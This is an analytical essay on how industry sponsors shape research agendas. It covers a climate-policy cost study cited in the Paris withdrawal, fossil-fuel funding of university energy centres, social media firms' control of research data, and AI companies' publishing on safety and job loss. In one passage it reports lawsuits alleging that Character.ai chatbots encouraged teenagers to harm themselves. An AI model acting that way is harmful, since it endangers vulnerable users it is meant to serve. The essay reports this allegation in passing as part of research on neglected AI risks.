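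Bernstein and colleagues were open about much of this. In a footnote to their key findings, they say that they did not count the benefits of avoided emissions, that the results "are not a benefit-cost analysis of climate change", and that the figures for 2040 are very uncertain. In another, they explain that the "jobs" are really "job-equivalents", calculated by dividing lost pay by the average salary. A 1% pay cut for 100 workers would count as one lost job. The losses are also measured against a growing economy, and even in the core scenario, national output would be roughly 30% higher in 2040 than in 2025.

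Some of their assumptions lowered the estimates. They treated the carbon that forests absorb, and cuts in gases other than carbon dioxide, as free.

### How one scenario became the cost of Paris

On 17 March 2017, Eule (2017), one of the Chamber staff thanked in the report, announced that meeting Obama's Paris commitments could cost $3 trillion and eliminate 6.5 million industrial jobs by 2040. Both figures come from the core scenario and depend on continuing to cut emissions towards the 2050 goal after the pledge ended in 2025.

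President Trump used the same two figures on 1 June, when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He also cited the loss of 2.7 million jobs, $7,000 in income per household, and 440,000 manufacturing jobs, "including automobile jobs". But in the core scenario, carmakers produce more in 2025, because high petrol prices lead drivers to buy more efficient cars.

Three days later, Ward and Bowen report, NERA objected that it mischaracterised the study to present the results as the impact of the Paris Agreement alone, and that selecting one scenario and one year made this worse. NERA also said that the study "was not a cost-benefit analysis of the Paris agreement", according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group. These objections were fair, but the first applies as much to the Chamber's announcement as to the president's speech.

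The Chamber's institute, now called the Global Energy Institute, defended the study and the president's choice of scenario. It said the core scenario was the closest to Obama's approach, and pointed out that his Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had asked for money to start developing rules for industry. It also cited a government model run in which a carbon price lowered emissions to about 30% below their 2005 level and reduced output by $269 billion in 2025. That is good evidence that the study's $250 billion estimate was not an outlier. But in the same run, 955,000 jobs were lost in 2025, about a third of the study's 2.7 million.

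The study may not have changed the decision. Trump had promised during his 2016 campaign to abandon the agreement, and his administration never published a formal analysis of its own. But the study gave him precise numbers to support his position, and Senators Ted Cruz and Rand Paul had already cited it to argue against climate policy.

### Scenario choice and parameter choice

Ward and Bowen, whose institute gets its money from an environmental foundation, list about ten assumptions they consider extreme. Their list mixes two kinds of fault.

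A model's parameters are the numbers and rules that describe how the world works. In setting theirs, Bernstein and colleagues assumed that electric vehicles would not spread beyond the baseline forecast, that wind and solar power would get little cheaper, and that industry could not capture its carbon before 2040. If these assumptions are wrong, the economists gave the wrong answer to their client's question. This kind of error is bias within a study, which a good reviewer can catch.

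The choice of scenario determines which question is studied. A perfect model would correctly estimate the cost of capping each sector separately and aiming for an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. That estimate misleads people only when they take it for the cost of climate policy in general. Leaving out benefits also narrows the question, much as the choice of endpoint does in a clinical trial. O'Connor and Freeborn also class publicising only the costs as a form of industrial distraction.

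The assumption that no other country would strengthen its climate policies is harder to classify. Bernstein and colleagues defended it partly on factual grounds, arguing that China's pledge differed little from what China would do anyway. But the assumption also determined which policy's costs they estimated. If American steelmakers pay for carbon and foreign ones don't, customers will buy more foreign steel, and American losses will be larger. That scenario is reasonable for a country acting alone, but odd for deciding whether to stay in an international agreement.

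Correcting the parameters would not have changed which question the models addressed. In the invented example, suppose factories can actually cut emissions for $100 a ton instead of $300. The first policy then costs $6 billion instead of $16 billion, but a cost-only study still shows a pure loss and still leaves out the cheaper policy. Critics can check a parameter against the evidence, but somebody has to pay to model a missing scenario, whether the model is about carbon or AI.

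### Who worked out the benefits?

The modellers can reply that a client is entitled to ask what something costs. Others can estimate the benefits, and politicians can weigh the two. The Global Energy Institute adds that the Obama administration had never properly analysed the cost of its pledge. On that view, the sponsors provided additional funding to fill a gap in the research.

Montgomery told Congress in 1997 that economists usually underestimate costs because they assume efficient policies, such as carbon taxes, when governments may choose less efficient ones. This is a reasonable argument for running something like the 2017 core scenario, but it doesn't justify leaving out the benefits.

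Bernstein still believes the earlier studies were sound analyses of costs, but he regrets that he could not tell "the whole story". He thinks the models were suitable for comparing ways of reaching the same climate target, and that people should not have used them to argue for doing nothing.

The EPA estimated the benefits of the Clean Power Plan in June 2014, before the 2017 study. It valued the cuts using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide, according to comments that NERA Economic Consulting published on the analysis. In *Written Testimony of Anne E. Smith, Ph.D*, Smith (2015), a NERA economist, told Congress that the 3,600 avoided deaths in the plan's reported health benefits had nothing to do with climate change, because they came from reducing other pollutants that the EPA already regulated. In *New Study Finds Technical Flaws in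 EPA's Methane Rule Analysis*, the American Council for Capital Formation publicised a study in which NERA argued that the EPA had overstated the benefits of limiting methane. So both the firm and its client were able to address benefits when the question was whether someone else had overstated them.

Independent economists often left out benefits too when they modelled the Paris pledge as a whole. Chen and Hafstead's 2016 estimate covered only costs. Purdue University's *U.S. Climate Policy Revisited* describes a 2021 study, done four years after Trump's speech, that compared how the costs would fall under different targets and trading rules. Cost-only modelling is a normal part of economics. Bernstein says his old firm's methods resembled those of a respected group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although fossil fuel companies fund that group too.

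In the 1990s, replies to the industry's figures came quickly but did not spread widely. The Clinton administration had its own, much lower cost estimates, and in 1997 an energy researcher, Florentin Krause, complained that the industry's studies ignored how businesses would innovate. The critique of Charles River Associates that Franta cites was commissioned by an environmental group and dates from 2005, 14 years after the firm's first study. In 2013 Senator Inhofe was still telling Congress that, as far as he knew, nobody had challenged the firm. Having some researchers study costs and others study benefits helps only if the same people hear both sets of findings.

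### University energy centres and natural gas

Fossil fuel companies also give money to universities, usually without commissioning a particular study. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, examined whether this money is associated with a more favourable view of natural gas. They collected reports from 26 energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada, picked out 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources, and used a program called VADER to score how positive or negative each sentence was.

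Almond and colleagues found that centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about gas than about renewable energy. Their sentences on gas were as positive as those of the American Gas Association, a trade group that promotes gas. Centres that depended less on such money wrote more positively about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. Only 23% of the reports published by centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford between 2009 and 2020 named their funders.

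Two Columbia professors, one of them at a centre that the study classed as fossil-funded, dispute the result. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al.*, point out that VADER measures the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. It gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." When they asked ChatGPT to rate the attitude to gas in 1,556 sentences from Columbia's centre, it rated 24% as positive, compared with VADER's 68%. About a third of the items counted as sentences were table entries, page headers or jumbled columns, and the item with the second-highest score was a list of references.

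These are serious faults in the measure, but they don't by themselves explain the gap between the two groups of centres. Random errors usually make such a gap harder to detect. Errors would create one only if they were more common, or more positive, in fossil-funded centres' reports. The ChatGPT test covered only Columbia's reports, so it can't show whether the gap would disappear if someone scored all the centres that way.

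Bordoff and Heal also note that centres with less fossil-fuel funding were more positive about oil than centres with more, although oil earns most of the donors far more than gas does. The less-funded centres were also more positive about gas than about wind. These results make it harder to believe that donors were simply buying praise for their products.

Bordoff and Heal's other main objection is that the centres study different things. Columbia's centre writes about energy markets and geopolitics, including Russia's gas exports to Europe, while many of the centres in the comparison group focus on climate change. A report on gas supplies will differ in tone from one on gas emissions, so they conclude that the difference could have "nothing to do with funding sources".

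That would answer a charge of influence, but not one of agenda-setting. Gas companies may give to centres that already study gas markets, which is selection, or a centre may take up gas markets because its donors care about them. Measuring the tone of sentences can't show which happened, or whether the slant lies in the topics or in the conclusions. Bordoff and Heal note in a longer response that Almond and colleagues acknowledge having no causal evidence. Columbia's centre says in *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* that its donations are for general use, which gives it discretion over how to spend them. Donors are therefore less likely to control its topics directly, but a centre may still consider what will please them. Comparing each centre's topics before and after it received a large gift would be a better test.

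Little other research has looked at the question. In 2024 Sofia Hiltner and five colleagues reviewed about 14,000 peer-reviewed articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding in all industries. Only seven discussed fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia*. The reviewers also found hundreds of ties between the fossil fuel industry and universities. They concluded that even this small literature shows a pattern of industry influence, according to Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy*. Seven articles are thin evidence for that conclusion, and the ties alone don't show that the industry influenced research. Geoffrey Supran, one of the reviewers, said that a conflict of interest does not necessarily imply bias.

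More recent work has mostly documented the funding itself. The Australia Institute's *Fossil-fuelled universities* reports that 26 of Australia's 37 public universities take money from fossil fuel companies, which fund 24 research centres. One of these is the University of Queensland's Centre for Natural Gas, but Queensland is a major gas producer, so the university might well study gas without the companies' money.

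## Social media: studying users more than platforms

Social media companies can affect the research agenda through access as well as money, because they hold most of the data needed to study their products. This gives them more control than an oil company, which can pay for economic models but can't stop other people from building their own.

Like a soft drink maker, a social media company would usually prefer research on what its users do. If people share false stories because they aren't paying attention, a reminder to check first might help. But if they share them because the company's algorithm keeps showing them such stories, the remedy may be to change a very profitable product.

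### Company ties in leading journals

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how common company ties are in this field and whether they are associated with particular topics. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals that mentioned social media or a major platform in the title or abstract. Their final sample was 295 articles by 1,210 authors.

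The researchers looked for any years in which each author had worked for, received funding from or collaborated with employees of Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), X (formerly Twitter), Google or Microsoft. They used OpenAlex and the companies' public announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. An article had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had a tie within the period covered by the journal's rules on competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

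| What Bak-Coleman and colleagues found | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A company tie that readers could identify from the article | 20% |
| A disclosable tie, whether or not the article mentioned it | 49% |

Authors declared no competing interests in 227 of the articles, but 42% of those articles had a disclosable tie. The same four researchers had argued a few months earlier, in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, that such omissions were not meant to hide anything. They had come across authors who acknowledged company funding but still declared no competing interests, which suggests that many scientists may not think of a past grant as a competing interest.

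The 49% is easy to overinterpret because an article counts if even one author has a tie, and articles have at least four authors on average. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but if ties were spread at random, about 61% of four-person teams would include someone with one. A tie may also have little to do with the article, since a Google grant counts even if the article is about Twitter. However, the search also missed many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited these articles and found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which the editors had company funding.

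A small group of authors had most of the support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author was funded by or collaborated with a company, counting each company separately. The average was 1.27 years and the maximum was 33. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie to a company, though it isn't clear whether company support made them prominent or companies sought out people who already were.

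Prominent scientists also edit and review other people's work. About a third of the articles with an academic editor had one with a recent tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of all articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That estimate depends partly on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, and anonymous reviewers may have ties at a different rate.

### Misinformation and platform dynamics

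To compare topics, Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the articles by their references, since two articles that cite many of the same works are probably about similar things. They found five clusters of 31 to 82 articles each, which they labelled misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour.

If companies had no preference among topics, about half the articles in each cluster should have ties, as in the collection as a whole. The figures for mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour were consistent with this. But ties were more common than expected in research on misinformation sharing, and uncommon in research on platform dynamics. The abstracts in the misinformation cluster tended to describe experiments on people sharing false headlines, while those on platform dynamics focused more on the structure and behaviour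 of networks.

This fits industrial distraction, with users as the competing cause. Company support may also have made the misinformation cluster larger. It has nearly twice as many articles as the platform dynamics cluster, but they get about half as many citations each, so the two clusters have similar citation totals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take the lower citation rate as a sign that scientists find the misinformation work less interesting. Overall, the misinformation articles have received considerably more public attention.

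The citation figures are hard to interpret, though. Across the collection, articles with company ties got about twice as much attention as the others, including more citations. But the cluster with the most ties gets relatively few citations per article, so something about the topic must also affect citations.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company ties changed what scientists chose to study (agenda-setting) or companies supported scientists whose priorities already suited them (selection). Because so few people have most of the support, a handful of productive research groups working on misinformation could also account for much of the pattern. And if companies publicized their misinformation grants more than other grants, the search would have found more ties in the misinformation cluster even if the true rates were equal.

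The "platform dynamics" label may also be too broad. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider research in this cluster likely to reveal harms from the platforms themselves, but a theoretical article on how information moves through a network may not examine Facebook's design at all. Facebook would have little reason to fund or avoid such an article.

The researchers disclosed some ties of their own. Google and Meta covered West's accommodation at two conferences, and Google also covered co-author Carl Bergstrom's. West was listed as staff on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. West and Bergstrom's centre at the University of Washington has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft. These ties would not have pushed the researchers towards their conclusion, but their earlier views might have. Cailin O'Connor, who co-wrote the paper on industrial distraction,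 is also an author of this study, and in October 2025 the group had already written that industry manipulation of research on technology was "well underway".

### Other reasons to study users

Researchers have good reasons to study users even without company money. To test a warning label, they can show headlines to volunteers in an online survey, add the label for half the volunteers, and ask everyone which stories they would share. To test a different ranking algorithm on a real platform, they usually need the company to run it. This helps explain why so much research focuses on users. It explains less well why company ties are concentrated in that research, since survey experiments need a company's help least. A company might still fund one because it could adopt the label.

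The public was also concerned about misinformation, especially around elections and during the pandemic. Companies were under pressure to act on false news and would have faced criticism for refusing to fund research on it. But the effect of social media on mental health was a major public concern too, and company ties were no more common than average in research on it.

The mental health result also does not fit easily with criticism of the companies. If companies mainly wanted to steer scientists away from damaging subjects, we would expect them to have few ties to research on whether their products make people unhappy. They may have supported less threatening questions within that topic, but the clusters are too broad to show this.

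### Which questions the data can answer

Until the mid-2010s, most social media companies let researchers collect posts and other records in bulk through application programming interfaces (APIs). Companies restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) recounts that Meta has since shut down CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers relied on, and that Twitter (now X) announced the end of free academic access in 2023. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that X told some researchers to delete all the data they had or pay $42,000 a month.

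The contents of the data feeds may matter as much as who could use them. The feeds showed what people posted and shared but very little of what they saw, and researchers couldn't use them to examine how the recommendation system worked. With data like this, a researcher can find out who shares false stories but not whether an algorithm had already shown those people more of them. By providing this kind of data, a company can get more research on its users than on its algorithms without rejecting any proposals.

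Platforms' terms of use can also limit what researchers can study. The terms typically require researchers who collect posts through an API to delete any that the company has removed. This protects users' privacy, but it also removes the worst posts from the data, so researchers will underestimate how much harmful material there was.

Access to data can shape the research agenda even if nobody intends it to. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. After several papers had come out, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate.

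A company can also avoid a question by never collecting the data. In documents given to the US Congress, four Meta employees alleged that the company's lawyers had advised its researchers not to collect sensitive data, including on children using its virtual reality products, because such data might attract regulators. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

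Research on some subjects depends almost entirely on company records. In an essay on the website of the Social Science Research Council, the author thought it highly unlikely that Facebook would ever release data for public research on its role in the Arab Spring uprisings, because businesses rarely encourage research that could hurt their standing with governments. A 2021 ProMarket article found almost no published papers on competition that used the relevant data from big technology companies, although economists would have many questions to ask.

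Researchers can sometimes get around a company by scraping, or using software to copy what is publicly visible on a website. But Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026) explain in *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* that the threat of a lawsuit deters many researchers, and that some journals accept certain kinds of company data only if the company has authorised its use. That rule gives the company a say over which topics the journal publishes, even when the editor has no ties to industry. Lancieri and colleagues also acknowledge that companies share more data than they did a few decades ago, and that their interests sometimes coincide with researchers' interests.

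European law now gives researchers some rights to platform data. But many researchers interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* said companies had turned down their applications without a sufficient reason. Others got access but found that the data didn't include what they needed.

### What labour platforms share

The best evidence that access to data goes with particular topics comes from platforms for finding work, such as Uber. For their article *The Epistemic Selectivity of Online Platforms*, which Harvard Kennedy School has summarised, Victo Silva and three colleagues examined 397 empirical studies of 57 labour platforms operating in Europe. Only 7% of the studies, or about 28, used data provided by a platform, and platforms tended to share data for research on subjects such as consumer welfare and sustainability. Soumaya Keynes was probably referring to this work in her August 2026 Financial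 Times column when she mentioned a recent study which found that European papers using platform data had focused disproportionately on consumers instead of, say, workers' rights.

Many studies still examine workers' pay, discrimination and working conditions, but most rely on interviews, surveys, fieldwork or scraping. These methods can reveal things that company records don't, such as how a driver feels about being managed by an algorithm. They are less useful for working out what thousands of drivers earn after costs. So the companies may have less effect on which questions researchers ask than on how well they can answer them. In the invented example of the two trials, the sponsor left the evidence of harm too imprecise to be useful, and selective data sharing could do the same to research on workers.

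A count of published studies doesn't show who asked for data and was refused. Economists interested in consumers may have been more likely to ask. Uber, at least, has shared data for some research on workers. Times Higher Education's *Bias fears over Uber academic research programme* (2020) reported that university economists had written at least ten papers with Uber employees since 2015, some of them on drivers. These papers found that drivers were relatively satisfied, though anxious, and benefited from flexible hours. Not every finding suited the company, but critics said that it selected its researchers by giving data only to "congenial" ones.

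### Choosing what an experiment measures

A company that agrees to a study, or runs one itself, can affect the design much as a drug company can. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives the example of Twitter's study of fact-checking notes written by users. The researchers measured how much a note reduced engagement with a misleading post but started counting only when the note appeared.

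Suppose people would share a false post 1,000 times without a note, and 800 of those shares happen before anyone adds one. If the note halves the remaining 200 shares, a study that counts only the shares after the note will find a 50% reduction, while a study that counts every share will find a 10% reduction. Both figures are correct. The first measures how a note affects the people who see it, and the second measures how much notes limit the spread of false posts, which is probably what a regulator would want to know. Later research found that delays made the notes substantially less effective.

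Many experiments also ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks. If social media makes people more extreme or depressed over several years, a short break may not undo much of that, so the experiment could find no effect even if the harm is real. Participants also still live among people who use the platform, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. As with short drug trials, though, this design isn't good evidence of a sponsor's influence, because independent researchers also have trouble finding people who have never used a popular platform.

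Some of the group's other examples concern how researchers judge a result, which is closer to influence than to agenda-setting. In a study of whether Facebook improved well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. A later collaboration between Meta and academics, on the 2020 US election, used stricter rules. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the equivalent figure was 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, so of the two standards, the looser one in the well-being study looks questionable.

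Meta had a good deal of control over the election collaboration. Two academics with existing ties to the company led the outside team, and they could recruit only people who had already worked with Meta through Social Science One. Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

During the study period, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they published. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) cites an independent analysis that found the research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. The measurements may have been accurate for the weeks around the election, but those weeks were a particular scenario, like the core scenario in the 2017 climate study, and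 readers could not have known this.

Companies have allowed some research on their algorithms. Facebook produced a study comparing the roles of its users and its algorithm in polarisation, and argued that users were more responsible. X's algorithm has been tested in experiments on millions of users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want companies and academics to keep collaborating, because this gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get. But outside researchers usually can't repeat these experiments, so a company's answer to a question about its algorithm may be the only one available.

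In a more recent project, Meta is giving four outside research teams data on its teenage users through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The teams may not ask for the specific content that the teenagers saw, engaged with or shared. Privacy is an obvious reason for this, but Meta's own researchers have looked at content. They found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image issues saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. That doesn't show that the material caused the issues, since teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies may have sought it out. To test whether it did, the four teams would need the content data that Meta has excluded.

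## AI companies: which risks and which effects on jobs are studied

Social media companies affect research mainly through the data they hold. AI companies hold data too, but they also do much of the research on their own products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, employ scientists to look for dangers in their models and economists to study how AI is changing work. So the company that profits from the product may also choose the question, own the data and pay the researcher's salary.

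### What the companies publish about risk

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities publish about generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. It draws on 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American research universities.

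To find papers on safety and reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "testing" and "oversight", which left about half the papers. An OpenAI model then checked the matches, leaving 1,178, and sorted each into one of eight categories. In most of their counts, the researchers split the credit for a paper among its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

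By this count, about one in six company papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with one in eight university papers. But companies concentrated on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation, which mostly happen before a model's release. They had largely stopped publishing on ethics and bias, and left that work to universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for keywords from eight areas they considered high-stakes for AI use. They found matches in 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI (4%) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). The 1,527 and 3,578 papers include ones that had nothing to do with safety.

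| Area | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
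| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

### How far the counts support the complaint

The gap between companies and universities is small. At the universities' rate, the companies would have written about 93 of these papers in five years instead of 67. The gap comes entirely from medicine and misinformation. Without those two rows, the companies' share is about 3.5% and the universities' about 3.2%. Several of the universities have medical schools, so it isn't surprising that they publish more on medicine. Relative to their output, the companies published twice as much on accuracy as the universities did, perhaps because mistakes annoy customers.

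The keywords are also a rough guide. A paper on using AI to summarise hospital notes would count under medicine even if it ignored every risk to patients, and only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers qualified as safety research. But Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports companies publish alongside new models, and these cover some of the risks. The true share of company research on high-stakes uses could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

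The clearest result is that hardly anyone had published on some of these subjects. Only 22 of about 5,100 papers dealt with effects on behaviour. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families were already suing Character.ai over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The data end in March 2025, so researchers may have begun to fill this gap since.

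AI companies have an advantage in alignment research because few universities can afford to train a large model. They have an even bigger advantage in studying how people use their products, because they hold the records of those conversations and outsiders mostly don't. Yet they publish little research on everyday use, so expertise alone doesn't seem to explain which subjects they publish on. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publishing such research because detailed records could reveal bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits.

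Another proposed explanation is that many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In that case, research priorities would reflect who joins the companies more than what the companies tell them to study. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and built a company known for its emphasis on safety, and researchers who join such a company probably cared about alignment already. Alignment also makes money, since people will pay more for a model that does what they ask.

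A study of whether Claude would deceive its users is about Anthropic's own product, and a bad result is embarrassing for the company. Such research doesn't shift blame away from the product, as Coca-Cola's exercise studies could, and it can't explain away a teenager's self-harm. But it could take up attention and researchers that might have gone to problems people already have.

Strauss and colleagues also have an agenda. They work for the AI Disclosures Project, with funding from the Sloan and McGovern foundations and the Omidyar Network, and they recommend that companies disclose more data. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but they chose the eight areas, and someone more worried about AI helping people build biological weapons would have chosen different ones and found different gaps.

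Published papers also can't show whether a company never studied a question or studied it and kept the answer private. Strauss and colleagues found signs that several of these institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. The same uncertainty applies to a dispute about OpenAI's economists.

### The dispute at OpenAI

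In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises the allegations. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left OpenAI that September, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources said OpenAI preferred to highlight good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to the executive in charge of global affairs.

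The allegations against OpenAI are mostly about publication, which points to influence (holding back finished work because the findings were unwelcome) rather than agenda-setting (discouraging economists from starting such work). However, neither outlet names a particular study that the company blocked.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. That answers a charge of agenda-setting better than a charge of influence, because a team can study more subjects and still withhold some of its findings. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it also puts AI into the world. He may have meant that a company that finds a problem should also help solve it, which is reasonable but could become an excuse for delaying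 bad news until a solution is ready.

OpenAI has since published research on job loss. Morningstar reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* put 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, and predicted that more of those jobs would be reorganised or expand than disappear. The report warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". OpenAI's economics team also lists layoffs and the distribution of economic power among its subjects in *The “How” and “Why”*. So the company is not avoiding the topic, but readers can't tell from a reassuring study whether the company has withheld a less reassuring one.

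The problem may not be limited to OpenAI. Brad Carson, a former university president, told the Washington Post that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). Carson isn't a neutral witness, because he chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic.

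### Choosing the measure before the results

Economists at Anthropic have tried to make it harder for their employer to hide bad news. In March 2026 Anthropic published a method for detecting job losses from AI, which it wanted to set out "before meaningful effects have emerged". Peter McCrory, its chief economist, told Keynes that by committing to a method in advance, his team had made it impossible to bury negative results.

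The method starts with the US government's list of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks that people hand over to Claude completely get full weight, and tasks where it only helps get half. The economists then score each occupation by averaging its tasks, weighted by the time they take. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers score zero. The economists use a government survey to see whether unemployment has risen more among the quarter of workers with the highest scores than among those who score zero.

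Anthropic found no clear difference since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But it also reported that workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a new job in the exposed occupations, a result that was barely statistically significant and would have been easy to leave out.

A company that publicly names its outcome measure in advance can't easily swap it for another later, as happened in some of the drug trials that Bero described. But the company still chooses the measure. Anthropic's economists chose unemployment because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one, which makes it a fairly direct measure of harm. It doesn't count people who give up looking for work or take a worse job, and the economists acknowledge that a slowdown in hiring young people might not show up in it.

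The method would also miss fairly large effects. The economists estimate that they could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point in the exposed group relative to the other. If the exposed group has about 40 million people, roughly a quarter of American workers, AI could put nearly 400,000 of them out of work without producing a clear signal. A rise in unemployment that hit all workers equally would also go undetected. Anthropic promised only to repeat the analysis "periodically", so it could delay publishing a result it disliked. Outsiders could follow the unemployment figures in a government survey, but the exposure scores depend partly on Anthropic's own records.

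It isn't obvious which results Anthropic would want to hide. A soft drink maker prefers studies that find soda harmless, but an AI company that predicts large job losses is also telling customers how much work its product can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and a White House adviser accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suits it. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that McCrory, the chief economist, expects AI to widen inequality, and that his team is studying whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Sponsors in other industries have tended to avoid such questions about the design of their products.

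### What usage data can and can't show

The companies' most distinctive contribution to this research is data on how people use their chatbots. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economics team for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share such data. But Tiku reports that when policymakers approached her at a summit in India in February 2026, she explained that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT can't show whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is about to replace that worker.

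Suppose a bank pays an outsourcing firm for 100 people who all use a chatbot to draft replies to customers' letters. The chatbot's records show 100 people working faster with AI. Then the bank buys an AI agent from another supplier and cancels the outsourcing contract. The chatbot's records now show that 100 people have stopped using it, just as they would if all 100 had switched to a rival product. To see the job losses, a researcher would need the bank's contracts or the outsourcing firm's payroll.

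In July 2026 Google published a report on AI usage that concluded AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated this in their headlines. Usage data can show that AI helps workers much better than they can show that it doesn't replace them, because people who have lost their jobs stop leaving records at work and are harder to find in the data.

Usage data have some value for studying job loss. When a business connects Claude directly to its own software, Anthropic can see that the business is automating a task, and it reported that customer service work automated this way was growing. But it can't see whether the business then dismissed anyone.

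Other records can fill some of this gap. Anthropic's March paper cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used data from the payroll company ADP and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 6–16% in exposed occupations. Researchers outside the AI companies can therefore study job loss if an employer or payroll firm will share its records. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. These findings are much closer to what Mishkin said was missing, but they describe one unusual company. A fast-growing business can hire a smaller share of juniors without dismissing any, which a struggling one might not be able to do.

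### Grants and the questions they favour

AI companies also pay outsiders to study the economy, and they set an agenda most openly in the terms of these grants. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited proposals, offering each project $25,000, a further $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to some of its usage data. The ten suggested questions include tough ones, such as which occupations are losing jobs, who isn't benefiting from AI, and whether AI concentrates markets in fewer hands. But applicants have to explain how data on the use of OpenAI's tools would help to answer their question, which favours questions that such data can answer. This requirement would be harder to meet for a study of people who have lost their jobs to an AI agent.

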